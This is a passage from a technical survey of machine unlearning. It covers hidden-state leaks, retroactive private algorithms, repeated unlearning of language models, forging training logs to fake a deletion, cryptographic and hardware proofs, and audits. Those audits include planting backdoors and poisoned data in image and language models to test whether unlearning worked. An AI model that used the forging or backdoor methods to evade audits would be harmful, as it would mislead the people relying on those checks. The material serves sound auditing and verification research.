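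A different leak can occur even if nobody reacts to the outputs. Some methods save time by keeping unpublished partial results, which may still depend on a deleted record. For example, a program could secretly store whether a deleted answer was yes or no. With each new output, it publishes a coin flip that lands heads 52.5% of the time if the answer was yes and 47.5% if it was no, whereas a retrained system would use a fair coin. Each flip on its own satisfies an unlearning guarantee with ε = 0.1, but after 2,000 flips, an observer who counts the heads can tell yes from no with almost 99% accuracy.

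Chourasia and Shah prove that certified methods can leak in this way, so they require the deletion procedure to keep no secret state that depends on the data. Neel and colleagues give two versions of descent-to-delete, and only the one that stores just the noisy weights meets this requirement.

In place of equivalence with retraining, Chourasia and Shah require the model after a deletion to be hard to distinguish from some output that depends neither on the deleted record nor on any request it influenced. They prove that no system can strongly guarantee this under adaptive requests unless it also protects the privacy of the records that stay. If it does protect them, the two guarantees add up:

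bound under adaptive requests = ε_deletion + p × ε_privacy

Here ε_deletion is the bound for requests chosen in advance, ε_privacy limits what one output reveals about any remaining record, and p is the number of earlier outputs that the people making requests have seen. The protection weakens with each output they can react to. The paper's method starts from the current weights and runs noisy gradient descent on the remaining data. The noise protects the remaining records and gradually hides the deleted ones.

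### Consistent answers and private answers

Computer scientists studied consistency in changing systems before machine unlearning existed. A retroactive data structure lets a user cancel a past operation and then answers every query as if that operation had never happened. History independence is stricter because it also applies to the contents of memory, which must not reveal even the order in which the remaining items were added.

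Suppose a program puts each new name in the first free slot of a list. Alice is added in slot 1, then Bob in slot 2. If Alice's name is deleted, a request for all the names returns only Bob, as if Alice had never been there. But anyone who looks at the memory sees that slot 1 is empty and knows that someone was added before Bob. The program could avoid this by keeping the names in alphabetical order with no gaps.

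The language models that Yu and colleagues tested did not meet even the weaker requirement about answers. The models' remaining three training stages were the same and in the same order, but their behaviour after unlearning still depended on where the deleted stage had been in the sequence.

Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, treat unlearning as a problem of keeping answers up to date, and add privacy as a separate requirement. They consider a program that receives additions and deletions over T steps and publishes an answer after each one. It must satisfy two conditions:

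- **Privacy:** adding or removing a single update changes the probabilities of the whole series of answers by at most (ε, δ), in the same sense as differential privacy.
- **Retroactivity:** if two histories have the same surviving data from step i onwards, their answers from step i onwards have the same joint probability distribution.

The surviving data include each record's arrival time, so a retroactive program may treat early and late records differently. A history-independent one may not.

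Their six-step example shows how the second condition works. Each deletion names the step at which the record arrived.

| Step | Update | Surviving data | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add a | a | 1 |
| 2 | Add b twice | a, b, b | 3 |
| 3 | Delete a b from step 2 | a, b | 2 |
| 4 | Delete a b from step 1 (there is none) | a, b | 2 |
| 5 | Delete a b from step 2 | a | 1 |
| 6 | Delete a b from step 2 (none left) | a | 1 |

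In a second history, a arrives at step 1 and nothing else happens. From step 5 onwards, the surviving data are the same in both histories. A retroactive program must therefore produce answers 5 and 6 with the same probabilities in both, so no one can tell from those two answers that b ever existed. The answers at steps 2 to 4 may differ.

A program can achieve retroactivity without any error by recomputing the exact count at every step. But exact counts allow a differencing attack, so privacy requires noise. Privacy doesn't imply retroactivity either, because a deleted record may still slightly influence a private program's later answers.

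### The tree mechanism

Some existing private methods are already retroactive. The standard example is the tree mechanism for publishing a running count. If the program added fresh noise to the count at every step, an observer could average much of it away, as with the repeatedly published noisy sum in the previous section. Reusing the same noise at every step would instead reveal each update, because the difference between consecutive counts would be exact.

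The tree mechanism avoids both problems by attaching noise to intervals of time. With eight steps, the intervals are 1–8, 1–4, 5–8, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and the eight single steps. The program draws one random number for each interval and keeps it. To publish an answer, it covers all the steps so far with as few intervals as possible and adds their noise to the current true count. At step 6 it uses the noise for 1–4 and 5–6, at step 7 it also uses the noise for step 7, and at step 8 it uses only the noise for 1–8.

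Each step belongs to only log₂T + 1 intervals, which is 4 for eight steps and 21 for about a million. A small change to the noise in those intervals can hide a record's arrival in every later answer, and a similar change can hide its departure. With ε = 1 and about a million steps, the typical error is therefore about 200, whether the true count is a thousand or ten million.

The mechanism is retroactive because its noise doesn't depend on the data. Each answer is a count of the surviving records plus noise whose distribution is the same under any history. Kaplan and colleagues show that retroactivity follows in the same way for all statistics that are sums over the records, and that published methods for private k-means and k-median clustering are also retroactive without modification.

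For other tasks, they can turn any accurate private algorithm with numerical answers into one that is approximately retroactive for each single answer. Once two histories share the same data, an accurate algorithm gives nearly the same answer for both, and a little extra noise hides the remaining difference. The bound weakens for several answers taken together, roughly with the square root of their number, so someone who collects many answers might still find traces of the deleted data, as with the coin flips above.

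### A task where consistency costs accuracy

Requiring both privacy and retroactivity can reduce accuracy. Suppose the program has to report how many different values appear in the surviving data. An existing private algorithm adjusts its noise to the amount of change, adding little to hide a value that appears once and stays, and more when values keep appearing and disappearing. When nobody deletes anything, its error grows only as a power of log T.

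Kaplan and colleagues prove that the error of any program that is both private and retroactive must grow at least like T^(1/4), even on histories without deletions. They first show that a retroactive program's answer at a given step can depend only on the step number and the surviving data. Every history with deletions leaves the same surviving data at that step as some history with only additions. So a program that was very accurate on histories without deletions would have to be equally accurate on all histories. That is impossible, because any private algorithm for this task has an error of about T^(1/4) on some histories.

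The adaptive algorithm avoids the problem by tracking past changes, including those involving deleted records, and using this history to set how much noise to add. Retroactivity rules out this kind of tracking.

The result is about long-run growth. For a million steps, T^(1/4) is only about 32, and ignoring constants, it doesn't overtake the cube of log T until T has more than twenty digits. The result also compares the two kinds of program only on easy histories. Kaplan and colleagues leave open whether there is a task for which retroactivity makes the worst case substantially worse.

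Unlike counts and clusters, a language model has no definite right answer that a program can approximate, and nobody has shown that a practical unlearning method for one is retroactive. Researchers have instead measured what happens when they apply approximate unlearning to these models repeatedly.

### Hundreds of requests to one language model

An unlearning method that works once may fail when a developer repeats it. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*. Each round damages the model a little, and the damage adds up. Requests also tend to resemble one another, so unlearning one set of data partly removes the next. If the developer then applies the method at full strength to that next set, the unlearning goes too far.

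In one test of repeated requests, researchers used NPO with a retain term to make a model unlearn five separate parts of TOFU, one after another. Before they reached each later part, the model already gave the answers in that part a much lower probability than at the start. Unlearning each part on its own, starting from the original model, did less damage than unlearning it to the same degree in sequence, and the gap widened as the sequence went on.

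Most such experiments stop after fewer than ten requests. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, made up to 300. They wrote synthetic texts containing personal details, copyrighted-style material and harmful claims such as rumours, and fine-tuned models on them. They then compared each unlearned model with one fine-tuned only on the texts that were to stay. To score the retained texts, they combined three measures of how well a model reproduces them into a single number R and calculated

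retained score = 1 − |R / R_retrained − 1|, or 0 if this is negative

A score of 1 means the unlearned model does as well on those texts as the retrained one. The table gives the scores for Llama-3-8B. ALKN is the method of Wuerkaixi and colleagues, and FIT is the method Xu and colleagues propose.

| Method | 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
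| NPO | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| ALKN | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Under gradient ascent, this model's accuracy had already fallen sharply after 25 requests. The larger Qwen3-14B lasted longer, scoring 0.68 after 60 requests, 0.27 after 120 and zero by 180. Under NPO, its score fell from 0.75 after 60 requests to 0.40 after 300. The number of requests a language model can handle therefore varies, and the decline isn't always steady. Gradient difference, which adds a retain term to gradient ascent, left Llama-3-8B with a score of 0.01 after 60 requests but 0.48 after 300.

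Common benchmarks can miss much of this damage. After 300 requests with NPO, Llama-3-8B still scored 58.4 on the general knowledge test MMLU, compared with 66.0 for the retrained model, but its retained score was only 0.09. It had kept most of its general knowledge but lost most of what it knew from texts similar to the deleted ones. Gradient ascent destroyed both kinds of knowledge, and the resulting model did no better than guessing on MMLU and solved no GSM8K problems.

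FIT counters the build-up in three ways. It skips passages that closely resemble earlier requests unless they carry new information, chooses a gentler or harsher method depending on how strongly the loss reacts to the text, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that text. The choice of method mattered most; without it, the retained score after 300 requests was 0.07 instead of 0.71.

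FIT compares each new request with the earlier ones, so the developer must keep the deleted texts or at least numerical summaries of them. A person who asked for deletion might object to that, and Chourasia and Shah warn against keeping this kind of stored state. The result also depends on the order of requests, because if two people submit similar passages, FIT unlearns the first and may skip parts of the second.

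Protecting retained knowledge can also weaken the forgetting. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests four successive requests to remove news articles. SimNPO alone reduced the model's knowledge of retained articles by 37%. Adding a term that separates the representations of forgotten and retained text cut that loss to 3%, but the forgetting score fell from 0.84 after the first request to 0.60 after the fourth. The final overall scores were similar, at 0.46 and 0.49. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, though over a short series. On the forgotten TOFU questions, its method stayed close to the results of retraining over five rounds of 80 questions.

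### Making the order of requests irrelevant

Some methods avoid the accumulation by never unlearning from an already unlearned model. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) trains a separate adapter for each request, always starting from the same original model, and then merges all the adapters at once. With 50 requests to a model that handles images and text, the original, reversed and random orders gave identical results. This consistency doesn't make the merged model equivalent to a retrained one, because each adapter still comes from approximate unlearning and the original model still depends on the order of its training.

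*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) also makes the result independent of request order, by leaving the model's weights unchanged. For each request, a language model reads the data and writes short rules describing which questions to refuse. The system adds these rules to a collection and checks each new question against the most relevant ones. The collection is the same whatever order the requests came in, and a request can be cancelled by deleting its rules. In tests with Qwen3-14B, the system refused at least 94% of questions about dangerous knowledge and 3% of general knowledge questions. The rules suppress knowledge without removing it from the model, so anyone with access to the weights can bypass them.

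A simpler option is to unlearn less often. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that unlearning became less effective as the number of requests grew, and that without access to the retain set the model itself got steadily worse. It recommends collecting several requests and handling them together. But everyone in the batch has to wait, and people outside it may need to respond to the result. In an example from *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a company processes all the requests it has received together and publishes the final model, which reveals Bob's personal information. Bob cannot respond by requesting another deletion, as he could if the company still accepted requests after releasing a new model.

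## Proving a deletion from training records

A company that receives a deletion request may be tempted to fake the deletion, because retraining takes compute, the new model may be worse, and the person who asked usually can't see the training data or the weights. One way to check is to test the model for traces of the deleted data, but as Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a model can pass one test and fail another, so a company could publish only the results that suit it. Another option is to examine how the company produced the model.

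### A log that someone else can repeat

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves. During training, the developer keeps a log of checkpoints, the minibatch used at each step, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads a checkpoint w_t, repeats the next step with the listed minibatch B_t, and accepts the step if

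distance between w_{t+1} and step(w_t, B_t) ≤ tolerance

The tolerance allows for rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order.

This works fairly well against a thief who has only the final weights, because the thief would have to invent a plausible training path from a random start to those weights. A provider could try to prove deletion with the same kind of log, by presenting one in which no minibatch contains the deleted record. But the provider already has a genuine log of the original training, and only needs to alter the steps that used the record.

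### A forged step

The model from the first section has one weight w and a loss of ½(w − x)² on each number x. A minibatch of 1 and 5 has gradients w − 1 and w − 5, which average w − 3. A minibatch of 2 and 4 has gradients w − 2 and w − 4, which also average w − 3. If w is 0 and the learning rate is ½, both minibatches move w to 1.5.

When the owner of the 5 withdraws it, the provider can replace {1, 5} with {2, 4} throughout the log without changing the model or its checkpoints. When the verifier repeats the training from the edited log, the results match the checkpoints exactly.

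Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call this forging. They prove that it becomes easier with large minibatches, because averages of many gradients tend to be close together. If b examples come at random from the same source, the chance that their average gradient is at least ε away from the overall mean is at most

σ² / (bε²)

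where σ² is the total variance of a single example's gradient. With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 10,000, this is 1%. Two minibatches that are both within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other, so one can stand in for the other if the tolerance allows it. A provider who can choose the minibatch size and collect unlimited data can therefore forge within any tolerance above zero. The theorem doesn't promise an exact match, or a forgery for a particular log that already exists.

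Thudi and colleagues also tried forging in practice, using LeNet5, a small image network, and the MNIST digits. For a step that had used the deleted image, they drew candidate minibatches from the other images and kept the one that led closest to the recorded checkpoint. With 1,000 images per minibatch, the distance was about 10⁻⁶. When they drew from a fixed set of only 1,000 images, it was still below 10⁻⁴.

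At this minibatch size, forging one step per pass takes more compute than retraining. In *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, Baluta (2023) reports that the experiment used 400 candidates, each of which requires a gradient computation, while one pass through the 60,000 MNIST images takes only 60 steps. Forging takes less compute than retraining when a pass has more than 400 steps. Even when it takes more, a provider might accept the extra computation to keep a model that works well.

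### Why the procedure matters

Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor a log of checkpoints can prove unlearning. An auditor could check only a provider's claim that it ran a particular algorithm. This is a serious problem for any definition that calls a model unlearned because its weights are close to weights that training without the deleted data could produce. If forging is possible, the original weights already meet that definition, and the provider need not do anything.

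The definition of exact unlearning in the first section is less vulnerable because it compares probabilities, and weights that some sequence of minibatches can produce may still be an unlikely result of retraining. Suppose the full dataset is 1, 2, 4 and 5. Without the 5, a provider could keep w near 3 by using {2, 4} at every step, but training on random minibatches drawn from 1, 2 and 4 would usually end nearer their mean, 2.33.

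Thudi and colleagues reply that a provider could also adjust how it samples minibatches until the probabilities match. That changes the training algorithm, so an algorithm-level definition has to specify the sampling rule as well as the formula for each step. The definition then makes sense, but an auditor still can't check it from a single trained model.

### When the verifier demands an exact match

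The forged step matches exactly in the toy example, but it was only close in Thudi and colleagues' experiment. A genuine step can be repeated without error if the hardware, software and random seed are the same and the settings fix the order of additions. A verifier could then set the tolerance to zero.

Baluta's thesis and the related paper *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) examine whether forging survives this stricter check. Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i at some checkpoint. A different minibatch of the same size gives exactly the same step only if

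z₁g₁ + z₂g₂ + … + z_m g_m = 0

where zᵢ is 1 for examples that are only in the true minibatch, −1 for those only in the forged one, and 0 for the rest. The equation has to hold separately for every weight in the network.

Checking every possible minibatch would take far too long, but Baluta found a test that can rule them all out at once. The test expresses gradients as whole numbers of a small fixed unit and uses only whether each number is odd or even. Adding a number has the same effect on whether a total is odd or even as subtracting it. So if some gradients cancel, then for every weight, an even number of them must have odd entries. If no selection of examples meets this condition, a forgery from those examples is impossible.

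In the example above, the gradients of 1, 5, 2 and 4 at w = 0 are −1, −5, −2 and −4. Two are odd, so the test cannot rule out a forgery, and one does exist. A second case has three examples and three weights, and each example has an odd gradient for a different weight and even gradients for the other two. Any selection of these examples gives at least one weight exactly one odd gradient, so no forgery exists. The test can rule out a forgery only if there are at least as many weights as examples.

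Baluta applied it to networks and datasets from earlier work on forging. It ruled out forgery at all 55 checkpoints.

| Network | Weights | Checkpoints | Average time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 61,706 | 25 | 23 seconds |
| ResNet-mini | 1.49 million | 25 | 22 minutes |
| VGG-mini | 5.74 million | 5 | 2 hours 40 minutes |

To fake a deletion, a provider has to forge every training step that used the record, so one step that can't be forged is enough to expose the fake. But the main tests covered only single steps and replacements from 400 minibatches of the original dataset, so a completely different path might still lead to the same final weights. An exact duplicate of the deleted record also has the same gradient, so the provider could swap the two. And the proof applies to gradients rounded to a fixed number of binary places, while networks normally train with floating-point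 numbers, whose rounding depends on their size.

Baluta also found that changing only the order of additions caused differences of around 10⁻¹⁴, which grew over five epochs until the models were clearly different. A verifier who repeats a whole run, instead of checking each step from its recorded checkpoint, would therefore notice even a very good approximate forgery. But an honest run on different hardware would drift in the same way.

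### Honest errors and forged ones

The original hardware may not be available for an audit, so Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how large honest errors are and whether forgeries could go undetected among them. They repeated training steps for a LeNet network on two kinds of graphics processor, using minibatches of 100 images. The table shows the approximate size of the largest errors.

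| Order of additions | Same kind of processor | Different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Not fixed | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Fixed | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

Known forging attacks usually produced errors much larger than honest ones. When the provider had to replace a whole minibatch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error, or at least 100 times with bfloat16, a less precise number format that developers use to speed up training. Replacing one example out of 100 was easier, and with bfloat16 the forged error was sometimes no larger than an honest one.

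Once a model fits an example well, the example's gradient is small, and replacing it with another example that has a small gradient is hard to detect. Early in training, the gradient is usually large and hard to imitate. The provider has to replace every use of the record, so early steps are a good place for a verifier to look.

Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed verifier can detect the existing attacks, but they also show how hard it is to choose the tolerance. A verifier who measures errors of 10⁻⁸ on one machine and sets the tolerance there would reject an honest log from the other kind of processor. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the verifier would accept the honest log, but Thudi and colleagues achieved about the same error with their larger minibatches. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, try to reduce the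 problem by controlling the differences between machines.

A generous tolerance also allows a cruder trick, which other researchers have used against proof-of-learning. If the tolerance is 0.01, a cheat can invent checkpoints 0.005 apart and list minibatches with gradients close to zero. When the verifier repeats a step, the model barely moves from the first checkpoint, so it is still within 0.01 of the next one and passes. The cheat needs to know the tolerance in advance, and some versions of the trick need a suspiciously small learning rate.

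A provider could also make up data instead of searching the dataset. Suliman and colleagues prove that made-up data can't give an exact match for a fully connected network with ordinary class labels if each minibatch holds one example. Larger minibatches can have infinitely many exact substitutes. For images with 784 pixels and a first hidden layer of 100 neurons, their condition guarantees this for minibatches of at least 115 images. But the altered images may have impossible pixel values, which a verifier would reject. They suspect, but haven't proved, that finding valid substitutes is computationally infeasible.

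### How rare forging data are

In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) ask what fraction of all possible data would work as a forgery. Suppose the model estimates the mean of points with ten coordinates, each between 0 and 1. The gradient for a point x is w − x, where w is the current estimate, so a single replacement has to match the deleted point in every coordinate. If each coordinate may be off by 0.01, a random point has at most a 0.02¹⁰ chance of working, or about 10⁻¹⁷.

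For a broad class of models, they prove that the volume of data whose gradient comes within ε of the target shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

d is the number of input coordinates and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the input hardly changes the gradient. In linear regression, r is 2. With 12 coordinates and ε = 0.01, the formula then gives 10⁻¹⁰ times a constant that depends on the problem. Dixit and colleagues extend the result to minibatches.

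It makes an accidental forgery very unlikely, but a forger doesn't pick data at random. To replace {1, 5}, the forger can choose any first number, such as 2, and solve for the second. The probability bounds don't cover data engineered in this way. Dixit and colleagues argue that such data would look unusual and that statistical tests could catch them. This is plausible for images, but they don't prove that every engineered example must look odd. A forger could also search the real dataset, where there are more than 10²⁰⁰ ways to choose 64 images out of 60,000, so one minibatch might work even if each is very unlikely to. Baluta's test is more useful here because it can rule out any exact match.

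None of the replies offers a way to identify the training data from a finished model, so Thudi and colleagues' point about final weights still stands. The replies show that a log is better evidence than the original argument suggested, at least against known attacks and with a carefully chosen tolerance. But checking every step means repeating the training, which Suliman and colleagues say may be impossible for large language models trained on web-scale data. The verifier also needs some assurance that the provider didn't choose the listed minibatches after the fact.

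### Cryptographic proofs of the procedure

Cryptography can provide this assurance. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. If a provider publishes the hash of a dataset, it can't later pass off a different dataset as the original.

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, build a complete protocol from such commitments:

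1. The provider and users agree on functions for starting, training and unlearning. The settings can include a random seed, so that the functions leave nothing to chance.
2. After every update, the provider publishes commitments to the new weights and the current dataset.
3. When data arrive, the provider proves that the agreed training function produced the new weights.
4. When someone asks for deletion, the provider proves that it ran the agreed unlearning function. It also proves that the dataset contains none of the records deleted so far, and that the list of deleted records has only grown.
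5. Each person who asked for deletion receives a separate proof that their record is no longer in the dataset.

The proofs are SNARKs, short cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly. A verifier can check one without the dataset, and much faster than by repeating the computation. A provider who proves a deletion and later restores the record would have to break the underlying cryptography to pass the checks.

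The forged step no longer works if the agreed unlearning function is full retraining with a fixed seed and sampling rule, because the function then determines which retained numbers go into each minibatch. The provider can't choose {2, 4} to get the right answer. *zkUnlearner* (2025), another system based on cryptographic proofs, adds defences against two known forging strategies: searching random minibatches and replacing an example with its nearest neighbour in the same class.

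The main obstacle is scale, because the proof has to cover every arithmetic operation in the training and so takes far more computation than the training itself. Eisenhofer and colleagues demonstrated their protocol on linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks that sort items into two classes. Verifying unlearning added little to the computation needed to verify training, but these models were vastly smaller than a modern language model. Users must also check the proof for every update, including those that don't concern them, or trust an auditor to do it.

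A valid proof also doesn't show that the agreed procedure works. One of the three unlearning methods that Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented subtracts the weight changes computed directly from the deleted example. As the first section showed, this subtraction can give the wrong weight, even if the provider proves that it carried it out correctly. Users therefore need a separate argument that the procedure does what they want, such as a proof of exact or certified unlearning.

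As with SISA, if training starts from an earlier model's weights, a proof that covers only the later training can't show that the deleted record had no influence on those weights.

### Trusted hardware and hidden copies

Trusted hardware replaces the mathematical proof with a statement signed by a chip, which takes much less computation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program. If the program also outputs hashes of its input data and the resulting weights, an auditor can check that the agreed retraining code ran on the committed dataset.

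This approach runs the training as an ordinary computation, so it should suit much larger models than SNARKs do, within the limits of the protected hardware's memory and speed. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Researchers have broken such protections, in some cases extracting the secret keys that sign the statements. Anyone with such a key could sign a false report of a deletion.

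Neither method can stop a provider from adding the deleted record again under a fake user's name. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open. A public log of all additions would help reveal a matching record, but an honest user might have submitted the same data.

A provider could also delete the record properly from one model and keep answering customers with the old one. Further proofs can tie each answer to the committed weights, which would expose this in a public service. They would not reveal a copy of the old weights that the provider uses only internally, or a copy of the record on a disk it never disclosed.

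## Testing a model for traces of deleted data

An auditor without a trusted log or a cryptographic proof has to look for the deleted data's influence in the model itself. A model retrained without the deleted examples may still do well on them, so good performance on those examples doesn't show that their influence remains. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that the right result depends on which data is deleted. A retrained model should fail on the deleted pictures if they were every picture of one class, but it should still label most of them correctly if they were a random sample. A useful test therefore needs some estimate of how a model without the deleted data would behave.

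### Membership tests with a separate rule for each example

The simplest membership tests use one loss cutoff for every example. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, instead uses reference models trained with and without an example to set a separate rule for it:

1. Record the probability p that each reference model gives to the right answer, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1.
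2. Fit a normal distribution to the scores of each group.
3. Compute the same score for the model under test, and see which distribution makes it more likely.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) adapted this to unlearning in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* and called the result U-LiRA. In U-LiRA, the first group of models trained on the example and then unlearned it, and the second never saw it.

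Suppose models that never saw an oddly lit photograph of a cat give the right label a probability of about 20%, and models that unlearned the photograph give it about 60%. A test with one cutoff for all pictures may count 60% as low confidence and indicate that the model never saw the photograph. If the converted scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, then under U-LiRA a model that unlearned the photograph is about seven times as likely to give 60% as a model that never saw it.

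Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made each one unlearn 40 different sets of 200 pictures. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best single-rule test were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, the single-rule test was right less than 55% of the time, which looks close to guessing, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. Privacy claims that rest on single-rule tests are therefore probably too optimistic. The unlearning methods ranked in a similar order under both tests, so the single-rule test, which needs less computation, can still help a developer choose a method.

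They also fine-tuned Google's language model PaLM 2 on random strings, invented private facts and false answers, and then tried to unlearn each kind. U-LiRA stayed at least 80% accurate on the private facts and the false answers. For the random strings, fine-tuning on the retain set worked best after two passes. By the tenth pass, U-LiRA was as accurate as before unlearning, because the model now gave the strings an abnormally high loss. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes whether anyone can detect that the model unlearned an example from whether the example's influence is gone. An abnormal loss reveals that a string was once in the data, even if nobody can recover the string itself.

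U-LiRA suits a developer testing a method better than an outsider testing one company's model, because the reference models have to go through the same training and unlearning as the model being tested. Its result for a single model can also be wrong by chance. Hayes and colleagues tested 100 models that had unlearned the same picture and differed only in the order of their minibatches, and U-LiRA classified ten of them as never having seen it.

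### Planted data

Someone who plants data in the training set knows in advance what trace to look for. A data owner can plant a backdoor by adding a small pattern to some of their pictures and giving those pictures a wrong label. A model that learns the connection will give that label to almost any picture with the pattern. After the deletion, the owner tests the model on new pictures with the pattern and counts how often the label comes back. With ten classes, it should appear about 10% of the time by chance. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) also uses 10% as its target. If the backdoor was strong, twenty pictures are enough, because a clean model has less than a one in 100,000 chance of returning the label ten or more times.

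The owner has to plan this before training and put deliberately wrong data into somebody else's model. Developers can also plant data themselves to test their unlearning methods. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods this way, on image classifiers and language models, and gave each method the full list of poisoned examples. Some of the poison made an image classifier mislabel one chosen picture, and some lowered its overall accuracy. A backdoor made a language model misjudge the sentiment of any text containing a trigger word such as "Disney". No method removed every kind of poison, even with a fairly large compute budget, and a method that worked on one task could fail on another.

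The fourth kind of poison was a new test that does the model no noticeable harm. The auditor adds random noise ξ to some training images, with a standard deviation of s for each pixel, and keeps a copy of the noise. After unlearning, the auditor goes back to the image without the noise and computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels. The score for that image is

(g · ξ) / (s × length of g)

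A clean model never trained on the noise, so ξ is independent of g, and the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training on the noisy image makes ξ and g slightly correlated, which raises the mean. Over 1,000 planted images, a clean model's average score has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so an average of 0.2 would be more than six standard deviations above the expected 0. This test needs one training run instead of hundreds, because the auditor knows the distribution of a clean model's scores without training reference models. However, it requires access to the model's gradients.

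Later work supports the finding, but its results are more mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on wrong labels and backdoors and found that success varied a lot with the type and setting of the attack. One method kept the model accurate when it unlearned 2,500 mislabelled pictures but not 5,000. *Position* (2026), which argues that people overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, cites the failures that Pawelczyk and colleagues reported. It explains that poison is an informative test because it changes how a model behaves on other inputs, so a model that merely avoids repeating the deleted text will still fail. But attackers design most poison to have a large effect from few examples, so ordinary records may be easier to remove.

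### From correct guesses to a bound on ε

The tests so far show whether some trace remains, but they don't measure it on the scale that certified unlearning uses. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, convert an auditor's guesses into a lower bound on ε, with δ set to zero. If the bound is higher than the ε that a developer claims, the claim is almost certainly false. The audit works as follows:

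1. Set aside a pool of data and divide it into batches.
2. Choose half of the batches at random. Train a model on these and the retain set, then unlearn them. Leave the other half out entirely.
3. Give the unlearned model to the auditor, who knows the starting weights and the data order but not which batches were chosen. The auditor guesses which batches the model trained on, and may skip the doubtful ones.
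4. Count the correct guesses, and repeat the whole process with new random choices.
5. Find the value of ε at which the chance of such a good score is at most 5%. A smaller ε would make the score even less likely, so the true ε is larger with 95% confidence.

To prepare, the auditor runs the training and unlearning many times with known choices and fits normal distributions to the scores, as in LiRA.

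The conversion relies on the definition of certified unlearning. Each unlearned model must be within ε of a model that never used the pool, so two models that unlearned different batches must be within 2ε of each other. If there are M equally likely choices of batches, the auditor can therefore pick the right one with a probability of at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + M − 1)

If the model was trained on one of two batches, M is 2. When ε is 0.5, the auditor can be right at most 73% of the time, so an auditor who is right in 90 runs out of 100 has shown that ε is larger. A true success rate of 90% would require an ε of at least 1.1, but the auditor may have been lucky, and allowing for that lowers the minimum to about 0.8.

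Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited two certified methods, noisy fine-tuning and rewind-to-delete, and several uncertified ones. They used an image network trained on CIFAR-100 and a small language model trained on Shakespeare's plays. The table shows the lower bounds for three uncertified methods. The pool was a random tenth of the images in the first column and came mostly from different classes than the retain set in the second.

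| Method | CIFAR-100, random pool | CIFAR-100, different classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton-style update with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |

An ε of 50 would allow some outcome to be more than 10²¹ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, so it gives no meaningful guarantee. The Newton-style update has a certificate for convex losses, but the network's loss is not convex, and this method did worst in the first column. The audit shows that a developer who cited the proof without checking its assumptions would be making a false claim.

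Both certified methods passed, with bounds far too small to contradict their guarantees. A pass here is much weaker evidence than a failure, partly because the two groups were tested with different versions of the audit. For the uncertified methods on CIFAR-100, each of the 4,500 pictures in the pool was a separate batch, so there were enormously many possible choices and a good score could support a very high bound. For noisy fine-tuning, the pool had six batches of 750 pictures, which allows only 20 choices. By the same formula, even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have given a bound of only about 3.2, so this version could not have revealed an ε of 50. Sarmasarkar and colleagues chose large batches because certified methods limit the influence of each batch, and the influence of small ones would have been too hard to detect.

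Noisy fine-tuning also scored about zero with a target ε of 100,000, which makes the certificate meaningless. Either its noise hides far more than the proof can guarantee, or the audit misses a lot. The researchers tried simpler problems with convex losses to find out how much the audit misses. For a Newton update certified at ε = 10, the better of two audits gave a bound of about 2.5, so a gap remains even on these simpler problems.

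The audit also tests a procedure that the auditor can run repeatedly, not a particular model that a company has delivered. It can't show that the company used that procedure.

### When a deletion leaves nothing to detect

If a model learned almost nothing specific from a set of data, it will behave like a model trained without that data, so an audit will find no trace of the data whether or not the provider deleted it.

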